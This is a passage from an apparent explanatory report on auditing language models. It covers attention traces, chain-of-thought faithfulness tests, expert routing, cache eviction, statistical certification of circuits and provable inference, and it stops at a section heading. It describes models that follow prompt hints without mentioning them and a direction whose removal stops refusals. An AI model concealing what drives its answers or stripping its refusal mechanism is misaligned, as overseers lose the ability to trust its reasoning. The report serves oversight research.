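Attention to reasoning can be useful even when it does not reveal how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) used it to help detect wrong answers from a model's reasoning. Long chains of thought contain many irrelevant or repetitive steps that make errors harder to detect, so they scored each step by summing the attention weights that its tokens received from the last token of the answer.

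On competition mathematics problems, steps that people had labelled informative received an average of 0.65% of the attention, compared with 0.33% for repetitive steps and 0.21% for irrelevant ones. The score is a sum over tokens, so longer steps tend to score higher, which could explain some of this difference.

Fang and colleagues then compared two ways of using the scores. One discards the steps with the least attention. The other uses the scores as labels to train a small network to recognise uninformative steps from their internal vectors. Once trained, the network needs no attention weights. The researchers measured success by the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, one detector scored 68.6% with the full reasoning, 80.5% after discarding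 low-attention steps and 87.3% with the learned filter. The learned filter also did better with the three other detectors they tried, by 1 to 3 points.

These results suggest that attention scores contain a real but noisy signal, which becomes more reliable when a network learns from many examples. Fang and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that scores for individual chains of thought vary with length and structure.

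However, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a guided network, the signal measures what helps a separate system rather than what the original model used. Low attention is especially weak evidence that a step went unused. Repetitive steps score low because later steps restate their content, but the model may have needed the earlier steps to write the later ones. In the letter-counting task, the final answer could give a letter little attention for the same reason.

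### From the prompt to the answer

Step scores also don't measure whether the answer depends on something in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. In the potassium case, the doctor might add, "I assume it's fine to start." The model could then approve the drug because of this remark while writing a chain of thought about kidney function.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the chain of thought, to the answer. They set three conditions:

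- *Sufficiency*: the chain of thought contains enough information to predict the answer.
- *Completeness*: once we know the chain of thought, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues test completeness by stopping the answer from attending to the prompt, and necessity by stopping it from attending to the reasoning. In both cases they calculate the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the original ones. Suppose a model normally gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. If blocking the prompt changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.002. If blocking the reasoning changes them to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. The answer would then seem to depend mainly on the reasoning.

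But information from the prompt can still reach the answer when attention to the prompt is blocked. The doctor's remark, for example, could pass through the running vectors at the reasoning positions, even if no sentence mentioned it. The test would then credit the reasoning with information that nobody could find by reading it.

Another pair of measures uses gradients. Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's embedding, then compare the total for the prompt with the total for the reasoning. This keeps the written words fixed, so the doctor's remark counts as an influence from the prompt even when the information travels through vectors at the reasoning positions. But each total is a sum over tokens, so a longer chain of thought may get a larger share just because it is longer.

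Jia and colleagues tested the measures by giving two models difficult science questions with a hint and selecting cases in which the hint changed the answer. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains of thought, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The gradient measures and a measure of sufficiency correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure based on blocking attention to the reasoning wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

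This counts against the blocking measure but only modestly supports the others, because any measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck. The completeness measure based on blocking was also a poor guide to how much a model trained to repair code relied on the prompt, because it varied erratically with the model's certainty about its answer.

Jia and colleagues also ran a more specific test, in which the same information appeared in both the prompt and the chain of thought. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a guess from "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. When the guess also appeared in the chain of thought, they changed it in one place or the other and compared the effects on the answer. During ordinary training, the answer came to depend increasingly more on the guess in the prompt than on the one in the chain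 of thought. The model also followed wrong guesses more often but rarely mentioned them.

They then tried training methods that discourage direct reliance on the prompt. One prevents the answer from attending to the prompt during the calculation of each training update. With this method, the copy in the reasoning mattered about as much as the copy in the prompt, or more, and the model mentioned the guess more often. Changing each copy separately showed which one the answer depended on. The attention weights on the two copies could not have established this.

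## Do reasoning length, expert routing or token selection reveal more?

Besides examining attention weights, an auditor could count the tokens a language model wrote before answering, record which of its modules processed each token, or check which earlier tokens the software kept in memory. The last two records contain true zeros, because a module that the model did not select did not run, and the model cannot read a token that the software has deleted. Softmax attention weights are almost never exactly zero.

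### Reasoning length

In the MIT study that compared people with reasoning models, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within problem types, according to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). The correlation across types was 0.97, but it was based on only seven averages.

Human response time is an indirect measure of how much computation a problem needs. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes, where they could count the steps a search algorithm needed. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the steps of a standard search algorithm called A*. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes built by a different method, this relationship disappeared.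 On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only five times, and it sometimes kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a reasoning trace depends on how familiar a problem is, not on how much computation it requires. Their experiment does show that a correlation between length and required computation on familiar problems may not hold on others. It is weaker evidence about leading reasoning models, because the experiment used a small model trained only to imitate traces, while leading models are also rewarded for correct answers. This difference seems to matter: in earlier work cited by Hu and Wang, models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces matched human response times less well than the models they imitated (0.34 against 0.64).

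Hu and Wang tested two open OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The correlations with human response times barely changed, and they infer that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens across problems. But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning on several tasks, so the test had little chance of finding a difference. Their arithmetic results are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version of a problem, such as one that required carrying. The 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that length reflects only verbosity.

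A long trace can also mean that a model is stuck. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that people's successful attempts at visual puzzles lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed on the same puzzles. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by one. *Don't Overthink it* (2025), which compared several attempts by each model, also found that shorter chains of thought do better on any given question, even though harder questions take more tokens.

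Even when a model writes more because a problem is harder, the token count does not show whether it ran the same process for longer or a different one. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the running vector from token to token and measured how directly it moved from start to end. Longer paths are less direct, which made harder problems appear to produce less direct paths. After a correction for length, harder problems produced more direct paths. In competitive programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for similar models without reasoning training. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and logic puzzles.

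A short trace supports a firmer conclusion, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes each token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting simple operations such as adding two numbers. For the largest model and a text of T tokens, the limit is:

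sequential steps per token ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

For a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the limit is 11,662. If the model writes only ten tokens, it cannot have followed a procedure that needs more than about 117,000 sequential steps. Comparing a potassium level with its normal range takes far fewer steps, so this limit would not help the auditor.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that can pass on only a fixed amount of information per token. They proved that the number of reasoning tokens it needs to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros grows at least in proportion to the string's length. GPT-5.2's token use also grew roughly in proportion to length, as one would expect from the letter-counting study. But the proof doesn't give a minimum number of tokens for any particular string.

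*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on how accurate a transformer can be without the content of its chain of thought. A model that exceeds such a limit must have used that content. This conclusion applies to the chain as a whole and rests on the model's accuracy rather than the number of tokens.

### How late a prediction settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tried to measure effort inside the model. After every layer, they converted the running vector into probabilities for the next token, which a model normally does only after the last layer. They found the first layer at which these probabilities came close to the final ones. If that layer was in roughly the last 15% (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), they called the token a "deep-thinking token". Words such as "and" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late.

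The researchers sorted answers to mathematics and science questions into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, then correlated the groups' average shares with their accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 over 32 combinations of model and question set, compared with −0.594 for token count. Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than those between individual answers, so these figures do not show how well the share of deep-thinking tokens predicts whether a single answer is right.

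The measure did help to select answers. For each problem in a 2025 mathematics competition, Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers and took a majority vote among the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens. This gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% when all 48 voted, and used about half as much compute. But they calculated the share from only the first 50 tokens of answers that averaged about 6,400 tokens. The share may predict success, but it can hardly measure the effort in the rest of the solution.

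Other results count against treating late settling as effort. When Chen and colleagues set a model to reason harder, its accuracy rose but its share of deep-thinking tokens fell. They suggest that the model spread its work over more tokens, so each needed less revision. For one model on the 2025 competition, the correlation with accuracy also changed from 0.869 to −0.698 when a different formula was used to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities.

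*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) compared two measures of how much of its depth a model uses. In one model, the direction of the running vector had largely stopped changing after about 40% of the layers, but the predictions settled only after more than 90%. Late settling may not be unusual, since *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) found it in most of six open models. Early settling does not show that the remaining layers did nothing useful, because they also compute keys and values that later tokens can read.

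### Which experts a router picks

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small router scores each expert from the running vector, picks the highest-scoring ones, and combines their outputs using weights based on the scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token. A routing record shows which experts ran, which attention traces leave out, but not what those experts computed.

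If experts specialised by topic, an auditor could check whether the potassium value went to a medical expert. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues looked for such specialisation in the model Mixtral, using texts from different sources. They found little difference in routing between topics and concluded that it followed syntax more closely. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b and found that some experts strongly favoured particular sources. It also suggested that an expert might handle several unrelated, very narrow subjects. A test of broad topics would miss this specialisation if those subjects were spread evenly over the sources.

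The text an expert receives can also be a misleading guide to what the expert does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in the late layers of the model OLMoE that perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert may consistently raise the probability of the same few output tokens but receive tokens from any subject, so the routing record alone would make it look like a generalist.

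Evidence that experts specialise in syntax is stronger, but their roles overlap. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that a bilingual model favoured experts 1 and 3 on grammar tests and experts 3 to 5 on syntax tests. Knowing that expert 3 ran would therefore reveal little about which kind of processing took place. Routing can also depend heavily on context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in models built from very small experts, 86% of the experts a token went through were different when its context changed. That study also altered the experts' activity to test what they do, which is better evidence about their roles than the routing record.

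The router's choices may reveal even less about difficult reasoning. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts the router chose for each token in correct solutions with other sets of experts that required the same amount of computation. It scored each set by the probability it gave to the actual next token. The router generally chose well when the model was confident, but at the uncertain tokens on which hard reasoning depends, its choice was no guide to which experts would do best. This held in four models. The chosen experts did affect the output at those tokens, but their selection doesn't show that they specialize in the kind of reasoning required.

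If the record shows that an expert did not run at one position, that is firm evidence about that position only. An expert that did not run when the model produced its answer may have run earlier, at the potassium value, and attention could then have carried its output to the answer.

### Which tokens a system keeps

As a model generates text, software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and a long chain of thought can fill the available memory. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to save resources: selection, which keeps every token but reads only some of them at each step, and eviction, which permanently deletes tokens from the cache.

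If selection leaves out the potassium value at one step, the model cannot read it directly at that step but may at the next. If eviction removes it from every layer and head, no later step can read it directly. Either exclusion is stronger evidence than a small attention weight, but the information may still arrive indirectly, as it can when the weight is zero. For example, if the software deletes "6.8" after the model has written "The level is high", the answer can still depend on the potassium value through that sentence.

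Many eviction methods delete the tokens that have received the least attention. This also tests whether those tokens were dispensable, and often they were not. *LazyEviction* (2025) found that some tokens, including intermediate results needed later, receive a lot of attention, then little, then a lot again. *ForesightKV* (2026) reports that the SnapKV method, which relies on attention from the last few tokens, often deletes tokens that become important afterwards, and performance drops severely.

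*Random Attention* (2026) deleted tokens at random instead. With the cache reduced to about a quarter of its size, random deletion was on average about as accurate as the strongest rival method across four models and six tasks in mathematics, science and code. It did significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons with rival methods. Deleting tokens from the prompt did much more harm than deleting them from the chain of thought.

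Attention scores therefore helped little in deciding which parts of the reasoning to keep. But as with removing single sentences, an unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need the tokens after they were deleted. It may have needed them earlier.

Accuracy on finished answers can also hide the damage from eviction. *EpiKV* (2026) reports that, with the strongest attention-based method it tested, completed answers were wrong about as often as without eviction. The failures came from runs in which the model repeated itself and never finished. Filling the cache with more tokens, ranked by scores fixed when the model wrote them, made the repetition worse. Which tokens mattered depended on what the model was doing at the time, and a score recorded earlier could not reflect that.

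### Comparing the three records

The table applies the three records to the potassium case.

| | Access | Use | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | Does not show whether the model could read the potassium value | Does not show whether the value affected the answer | Excludes procedures with too many sequential steps |
| Expert routing | Shows which experts ran, but not what information reached them | Shows that the chosen experts contributed at one position, not that the answer depended on them | Gives a clue if earlier experiments have established what an expert does |
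| Token selection or eviction | Excludes direct reading of the value while it is unavailable | Deleting the value and comparing answers tests whether the model still needed it | Does not show how the model processed the value |

Expert routing is the most relevant of the three to whether the model compared 6.8 with the normal range, because experts perform part of the computation. Suppose earlier experiments had found an expert that responds to abnormal laboratory values. The auditor could use the routing record to find where that expert ran, disable it there, and see whether the model still refused the drug. A changed answer would be evidence that the expert mattered, but the model might refuse the drug at any abnormal value. To rule out that shortcut, the auditor would also need to test a patient with low potassium.

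## What would it take to certify a claim about a computation?

An auditor who disables an expert and sees the answer change has evidence that the expert matters. To certify the claim, the auditor also needs a limit on how often the same method would produce false claims. He et al. worked out when an experiment can meet such a limit and how many trials it needs. They tested their theory on four-unit networks and on language models.

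### The nearest rival

He et al. consider claims that some property of a mechanism exceeds a threshold, such as "swapping the outputs of these two heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time". In an experiment, the experimenter chooses among actions, each of which consists of putting the system into some state, letting it run and recording chosen parts of it.

A rival is any mechanism that would make the claim false. A certificate with error rate α is a rule for deciding, after each trial, whether to stop and assert the claim. If the true mechanism is a rival, the probability of ever asserting the claim must be at most α, whichever rival it is, however long the experiment runs, and however the experimenter chooses the actions. Unlike a probability from Bayes' theorem, this guarantee does not depend on how plausible the claim seemed beforehand. But never asserting the claim would also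 meet the guarantee, so a useful certificate must also let the experimenter assert a true claim within a reasonable number of trials.

That number depends on D*, the information distance from the true mechanism to the nearest rival:

D* = max_w min_r Σ_a w_a × KL(P_a ‖ R_a)

- P_a is the set of probabilities for the outcomes of action a under the true mechanism.
- R_a is the set of probabilities for the same outcomes under rival r.
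- KL is the divergence between them, which equals the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one trial.
- w_a is the share of trials that the experimenter spends on action a.

The sum is the average evidence per trial against one rival. The minimum picks the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the true mechanism, counting mechanisms exactly on the threshold as rivals. The maximum picks the mix of actions that separates the two best. He and colleagues proved that any certificate sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least this many trials:

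average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

At an error rate of 5%, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3.0. If D* is 0.01, the experiment needs about 300 trials on average.

A distance of about 0.01 arises if swapping two heads changes the answer 94% of the time and the claim is that it does so more than 90% of the time. The nearest rival succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so the distance is:

0.94 × ln(0.94 / 0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06 / 0.10) ≈ 0.0102

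If the true rate were 91%, the distance would be only 0.00057, and the experiment would need at least 5,200 trials. Reducing the gap from four percentage points to one multiplies the number of trials needed to certify the claim by about 18.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. In the simplest case, a rival mechanism produces exactly the same data as the true one, so a rule that sees only the data must assert the claim equally often under both. Since the rule may assert the claim at most 5% of the time under the rival, it can assert it at most 5% of the time when the claim is true.

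He and colleagues built two four-unit networks with this problem. In one, each unit reads the other three. In the other, each unit after the first copies the one before it, forming a chain. Two steps after the experimenter sets the input, the output matches it 57.8% of the time in both networks. An experimenter who records only that output can never certify a claim about how the units work together if the claim is true of only one network. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes the networks with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

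### What a passive record can certify

He and colleagues do not apply their theory to attention traces, so what it implies about them is an inference. The two bracket models have identical attention, but one only counts brackets while the other also checks their nesting. If an auditor runs the nesting model on many strings and saves only the attention weights, the counting model is a rival to the claim that the model checks nesting, and it leaves the same record. The distance D* is therefore zero, and collecting more traces does not help. Saving the outputs too makes D* positive, but only if the strings include one on which the two rules disagree, such as "())(".

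The same problem affects claims that a model used a piece of information. Two models could give the potassium value identical attention weights while later layers respond to the copied information in only one of them, so attention weights alone cannot certify which model the auditor has.

However, a passive record can certify some claims about the attention weights themselves. To establish that a head gives the potassium value more than half of its weight in over 90% of patient records, an auditor only has to draw patient records at random and count how many meet that condition.

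An auditor can also make D* positive by ruling out rivals on other grounds, such as an assumption that the model's design excludes them. The certificate then depends on that assumption. *Position* (2026), which examines ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions when they make causal claims.

Recording more internal activity may not remove the ambiguity. In one family of five-unit networks, He and colleagues left two units unrecorded. Each unrecorded unit has a fidelity between 0 and 1, a measure of how reliably it works. Recordings of the other three units, however long, depend on the two fidelities only through their product. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same record as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one unrecorded unit to a chosen value, even once, can distinguish these cases.

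### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention runs a model on two prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run, the donor, into the other. In one example from He and colleagues, Mary and John go to a store, and the prompt breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The researchers ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with those from the donor run. They counted the intervention as successful if the model then preferred "John".

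If swapping a set of heads usually succeeds, those heads carry information that determines the choice between the two names. He and colleagues define a circuit's size as the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

The study compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The table shows three of them, with a threshold of 90%.

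| | GPT-2 small | Model with seed 81 | Model with seed 343 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Success rate of the best single head | 7.2% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Success rate of the best pair | 46.6% | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| Success rate of the best three heads | 90.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Circuit size | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Typical number of interventions to certify that this many heads suffice | 93,916 | 391 | 72,728 |

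GPT-2 small's best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time, so the threshold alone doesn't explain why it differs from the other models. But circuit size can also change for trivial reasons. He et al. followed another of the five models through the second half of its training, using a threshold of 95%. Its best pair's success rate moved between 93.7% and 96.3%, so the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

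The last row of the table shows that a narrow margin requires many more interventions. Two heads suffice in both seed models, but certifying this takes nearly 200 times as many interventions in the model whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time as in the one whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time.

Researchers usually test many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report the best result, which favours sets that scored well by chance. He and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false claim when the best set is actually half a percentage point below the threshold. It happened 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 audits of false claims.

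They then audited seven instruction-tuned models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on completing sentences with names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. A search proposed sets of attention heads, and the researchers registered each claim and its expected cost before testing it on newly drawn prompts. The guarantee does not depend on how good the search is, because only trials run after a set was proposed count as evidence for it.

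Of 223 audited claims, 220 received a certificate, each after between 32 and 45,329 interventions. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the range predicted with 80% confidence. Each certificate allows a 5% chance of error, so a few of the 220 could have been false. But in a separate check on thousands of new prompts, every certified set exceeded its threshold.

The three claims that failed all concerned the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. After 200,000 interventions on each claim, the most-tested sets had success rates of 98.04 to 98.10%. If those were the true rates, the lower bound alone would require between about 115,000 and 730,000 interventions. The claims may well be true, but the audits could not establish them within the budget.

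Certifying that no smaller set of heads would suffice is much harder than certifying that a given set does. A single working set shows that three heads are enough, but showing that two are not requires ruling out every pair. This took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model and task. He et al. certified the exact circuit size in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task that they audited. On the capital cities task, three related models were all at least 99.9% accurate, but one used two heads and the others used three.

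He and colleagues also audited a suggestion from earlier research that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its running vector. In each of five models, they needed only 120 to 200 trials to certify that the model would refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests once some such direction was removed. The models refused 65 to 91% of these requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. A program counted an answer as a refusal if one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 12 tokens. The result shows that refusal depends on the direction, but not how the model recognises a harmful request.

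### A set of prompts or a single run

Each of these certificates concerns an average over a set of prompts. For the sentences about names, He and colleagues drew the prompts from 12 templates and 149 first names. A certificate for two heads means that swapping some pair of heads at the last token succeeds more than 90% of the time on prompts drawn this way. It does not cover other kinds of text or describe what happened in any particular run.

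Suppose an auditor certifies that swapping certain heads between records with high and normal potassium changes the model's advice in more than 90% of cases. The patient whose treatment is in dispute may be an exception, perhaps because severe kidney disease would have led the model to refuse the drug anyway. The 90% would not be a good estimate of the probability for this patient, because people rarely choose cases to investigate at random and instead choose them because something was unusual.

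The auditor can instead intervene on the disputed run itself. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a network's internal values and output are fixed once the input and the intervention are fixed. The auditor therefore needs no statistics to establish the effect of a single intervention on a single run. If copying the heads' outputs from a run with a level of 4.2 changes "no" to "yes", the auditor knows that copying them was enough to reverse this answer.

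The result can also be measured in degrees. Asiaee describes a recovery score, which the auditor could apply to the log probability of "no" minus that of "yes". Here the auditor starts from the normal level of 4.2 and copies in the heads' outputs from the run with 6.8:

recovery = (patched − low) / (high − low)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the run with 6.8 and −2 in the run with 4.2. If copying the heads' outputs raises the −2 to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the copied outputs account for half of the difference between the runs. Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1, so it does not show when an intervention overshoots.

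Certifying a procedure claim takes more than one intervention, even for a single run, because comparing a level with its normal range means responding in a certain way to many possible levels. Swaps between 6.8 and 4.2 cannot distinguish this comparison from a shortcut that refuses the drug at any abnormal value, so the auditor would also have to try a donor with an abnormally low level, such as 2.8. Values just above and below 5 would test whether the model uses the right boundary.

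Like the choice of prompts, the choice of interventions is part of a claim. Asiaee describes tests that swap each part of a proposed mechanism with some probability. A probability of 0.1 tests whether the explanation holds under small changes, while 0.5 tests whether it holds under much more severe ones. Both tests produce an average called "fidelity", but a high score at one probability does not certify the explanation at the other.

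### What interventions can miss

A certificate's error rate includes the risk of an unlucky sample, but not the risk of wrongly inferring what a model normally does from what it does under an intervention.

An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because each copied output comes from an ordinary run, but the combination may still be unnatural. If an auditor copies one head's output from a run with a level of 4.2 into a run with 6.8, that head carries a normal level while other heads may still carry a high one. The model's answer may then show how it handles a contradiction. An unusual state could also activate units that are normally idle, changing the answer through a route the model does not ordinarily use. Blocking all attention to a sentence, as in the experiments on written reasoning, carries a similar risk.

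Compensation causes the opposite mistake. The heads that He and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small include several "backup name movers" from earlier research on the same task. These backups help copy the right name into the answer when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do so. An auditor who disabled only the main heads might see little change and wrongly conclude that the model had not used them.

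Testing heads in sets helps account for compensation, but only if the set includes the backup heads. In GPT-2 small, the best single head had a success rate of only 7.2%, so someone who tested heads one at a time could have concluded that no head mattered much. Replacing a head's output with a normal-looking one may also trigger less compensation than switching the head off.

If altering a component leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use the component. A changed answer is stronger evidence that it did, if the altered state resembles one that occurs naturally. Auditors can check for missed uses and unnatural states by using several kinds of intervention and comparing the altered internal values with those from ordinary runs.

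Even a successful swap in a natural state identifies only part of a mechanism. The three heads that suffice in GPT-2 small belong to a group that the earlier research found steers later heads away from the repeated name. Swapping them works because the later heads then copy the other name, so the certified set can redirect the computation but does not carry out all of it.

### Recomputing a trace

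An auditor who has the model's weights and the full text of a run does not need a saved attention trace. The weights and the text determine every attention weight, so the auditor can recompute the trace by running the model on the text again. The auditor can also inspect the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and can intervene in the computation.

The recomputed numbers may differ slightly because of rounding. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results depend on the software and on how many requests are processed together. The auditor should keep the original text, including any hidden reasoning, instead of letting the model generate it again, and should record the exact model version.

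A saved trace can still help check whether those records are correct. If it differs from the recomputed one by more than rounding allows, the text, the model or the trace is not what the auditor was told. Some verification methods use other internal values in this way. MATS, a research programme for AI safety, lists one called Activation-DiFR, which compresses a model's internal values into short fingerprints. Using only two output tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a version whose parameters had been rounded to 4 bits.

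By contrast, a hospital that uses a model over the internet receives a reply and perhaps a heat map, but it cannot recompute either. The heat map might come from another model or another patient's record, or the provider might have edited it to look sensible. Without a further check, the hospital has to trust the provider before it can draw even the modest conclusions that a genuine trace would support.

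### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can remove some of this need for trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment is a short code calculated from the model's weights. The provider cannot later change the weights without changing the code, and a client can check a proof without having the weights.

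In Solberg's system, Sable, the provider first converts the model into a program that uses only whole numbers, because a proof has to establish exact relations and ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that vary from run to run. The program's intermediate values form a record of about 600 billion entries for a text of 16,384 tokens. The provider commits to this record and answers random checks on whether the entries follow from one another. An algebraic encoding spreads any false entry across the record, so a small number of checks is almost certain to detect it. Solberg puts the error at 2^−103, far below the 5% that He and colleagues allow, but the two figures apply to different kinds of claims.

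Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, proves inference for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Most of the table's details about FlashProve come from Solberg's comparison of it with Sable. Its overhead figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

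| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops | One token by default, with a looser check of every token as an option |
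| Whether it hides the weights | No | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Only two of the systems had reported comparisons with ordinary inference, and they were between 10 and 1,000 times slower. These two overheads are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things about different models.

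Sable suits auditors of openly available models better than it suits hospitals. Its proofs are large, and checking one takes about 19 seconds on a single processor core. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely.

Converting a model to whole numbers also changes it. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A certificate about the original model's circuits would not automatically apply to the version the provider runs and proves, so an auditor would have to repeat the interventions on that version.

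For the patient with high potassium, a proof would show that the committed model produced "no" from this record. It would not show whether the model compared the level with the normal range or refused the drug because the number was abnormal. Both procedures are valid computations, and the provider could prove either.

A proof could in principle cover the heat map too. Sable's record already includes every attention weight, rounded to 10 bits, so a provider could extend the proof to show that a certain head gave the potassium value a weight of 0.62. This would rule out an invented or edited heat map, but the hospital would still have the same doubts about the weight's influence.

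Proving the results of interventions would be more informative. An interchange intervention is also a computation, so a provider could run one on a secret model and prove the result to an outside auditor. At Solberg's price, 300 interventions with two runs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $38. This estimate is rough because Sable and FlashProve prove ordinary inference, and developers would have to adapt them. The auditor would also have to choose the prompts, or draw them at random after the provider had committed to the model. Otherwise the provider could choose to prove only the interventions that succeeded.

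## What can attention traces contribute to oversight?

Overseers could use attention traces to choose runs to inspect, to find hypotheses for causal tests, to question a model's account of what it consulted, or to provide one input to a trained detector. Certifying one claim about a model can take thousands of interventions, and a company that runs a model for millions of users cannot do that for every reply. But much of oversight consists of decisions that take less work, such as choosing which replies a person should read. A signal that is often wrong can still help with these, as long as somebody checks the cases it picks out.

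### Seventeen billion weights

Nobody can read the full trace of a long run. Suppose a model with 48 layers of 40 heads processes 4,208 tokens. Each position can attend to itself and to everything before it, so each head produces about 8.9 million weights (4,208 × 4,209 / 2). The 1,920 heads together produce about 17 billion, which would take a person about 540 years to read at one weight per second.

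Any practical use therefore starts from a summary, and the choice of summary can determine whether the trace looks informative. *MAGIC* (2026) used attention to detect hallucinations (made-up content) in medical models' answers about images. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. For one model and set of questions, a summary of all the attention weights scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while summaries of only the weights on the text and only the weights on the image scored 0.70 and 0.71, respectively.

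*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute summaries of attention without storing the weights. To find the share of a head's attention that goes to the prompt, the software keeps a separate running total for the prompt tokens alongside FlashAttention's own totals, then divides it by the full total. It can also look up the weight on a position chosen in advance, such as the potassium value, with little extra computation. Finding which positions received the most attention overall requires a second pass, because no weight is final until the head has scored every position.

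In a model with 8 billion parameters, computing a wide range of summaries for every attention head added 16% to the running time for 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for 35,000. This overhead is small enough for an operator to compute the summaries on every run.

### Choosing which runs to inspect

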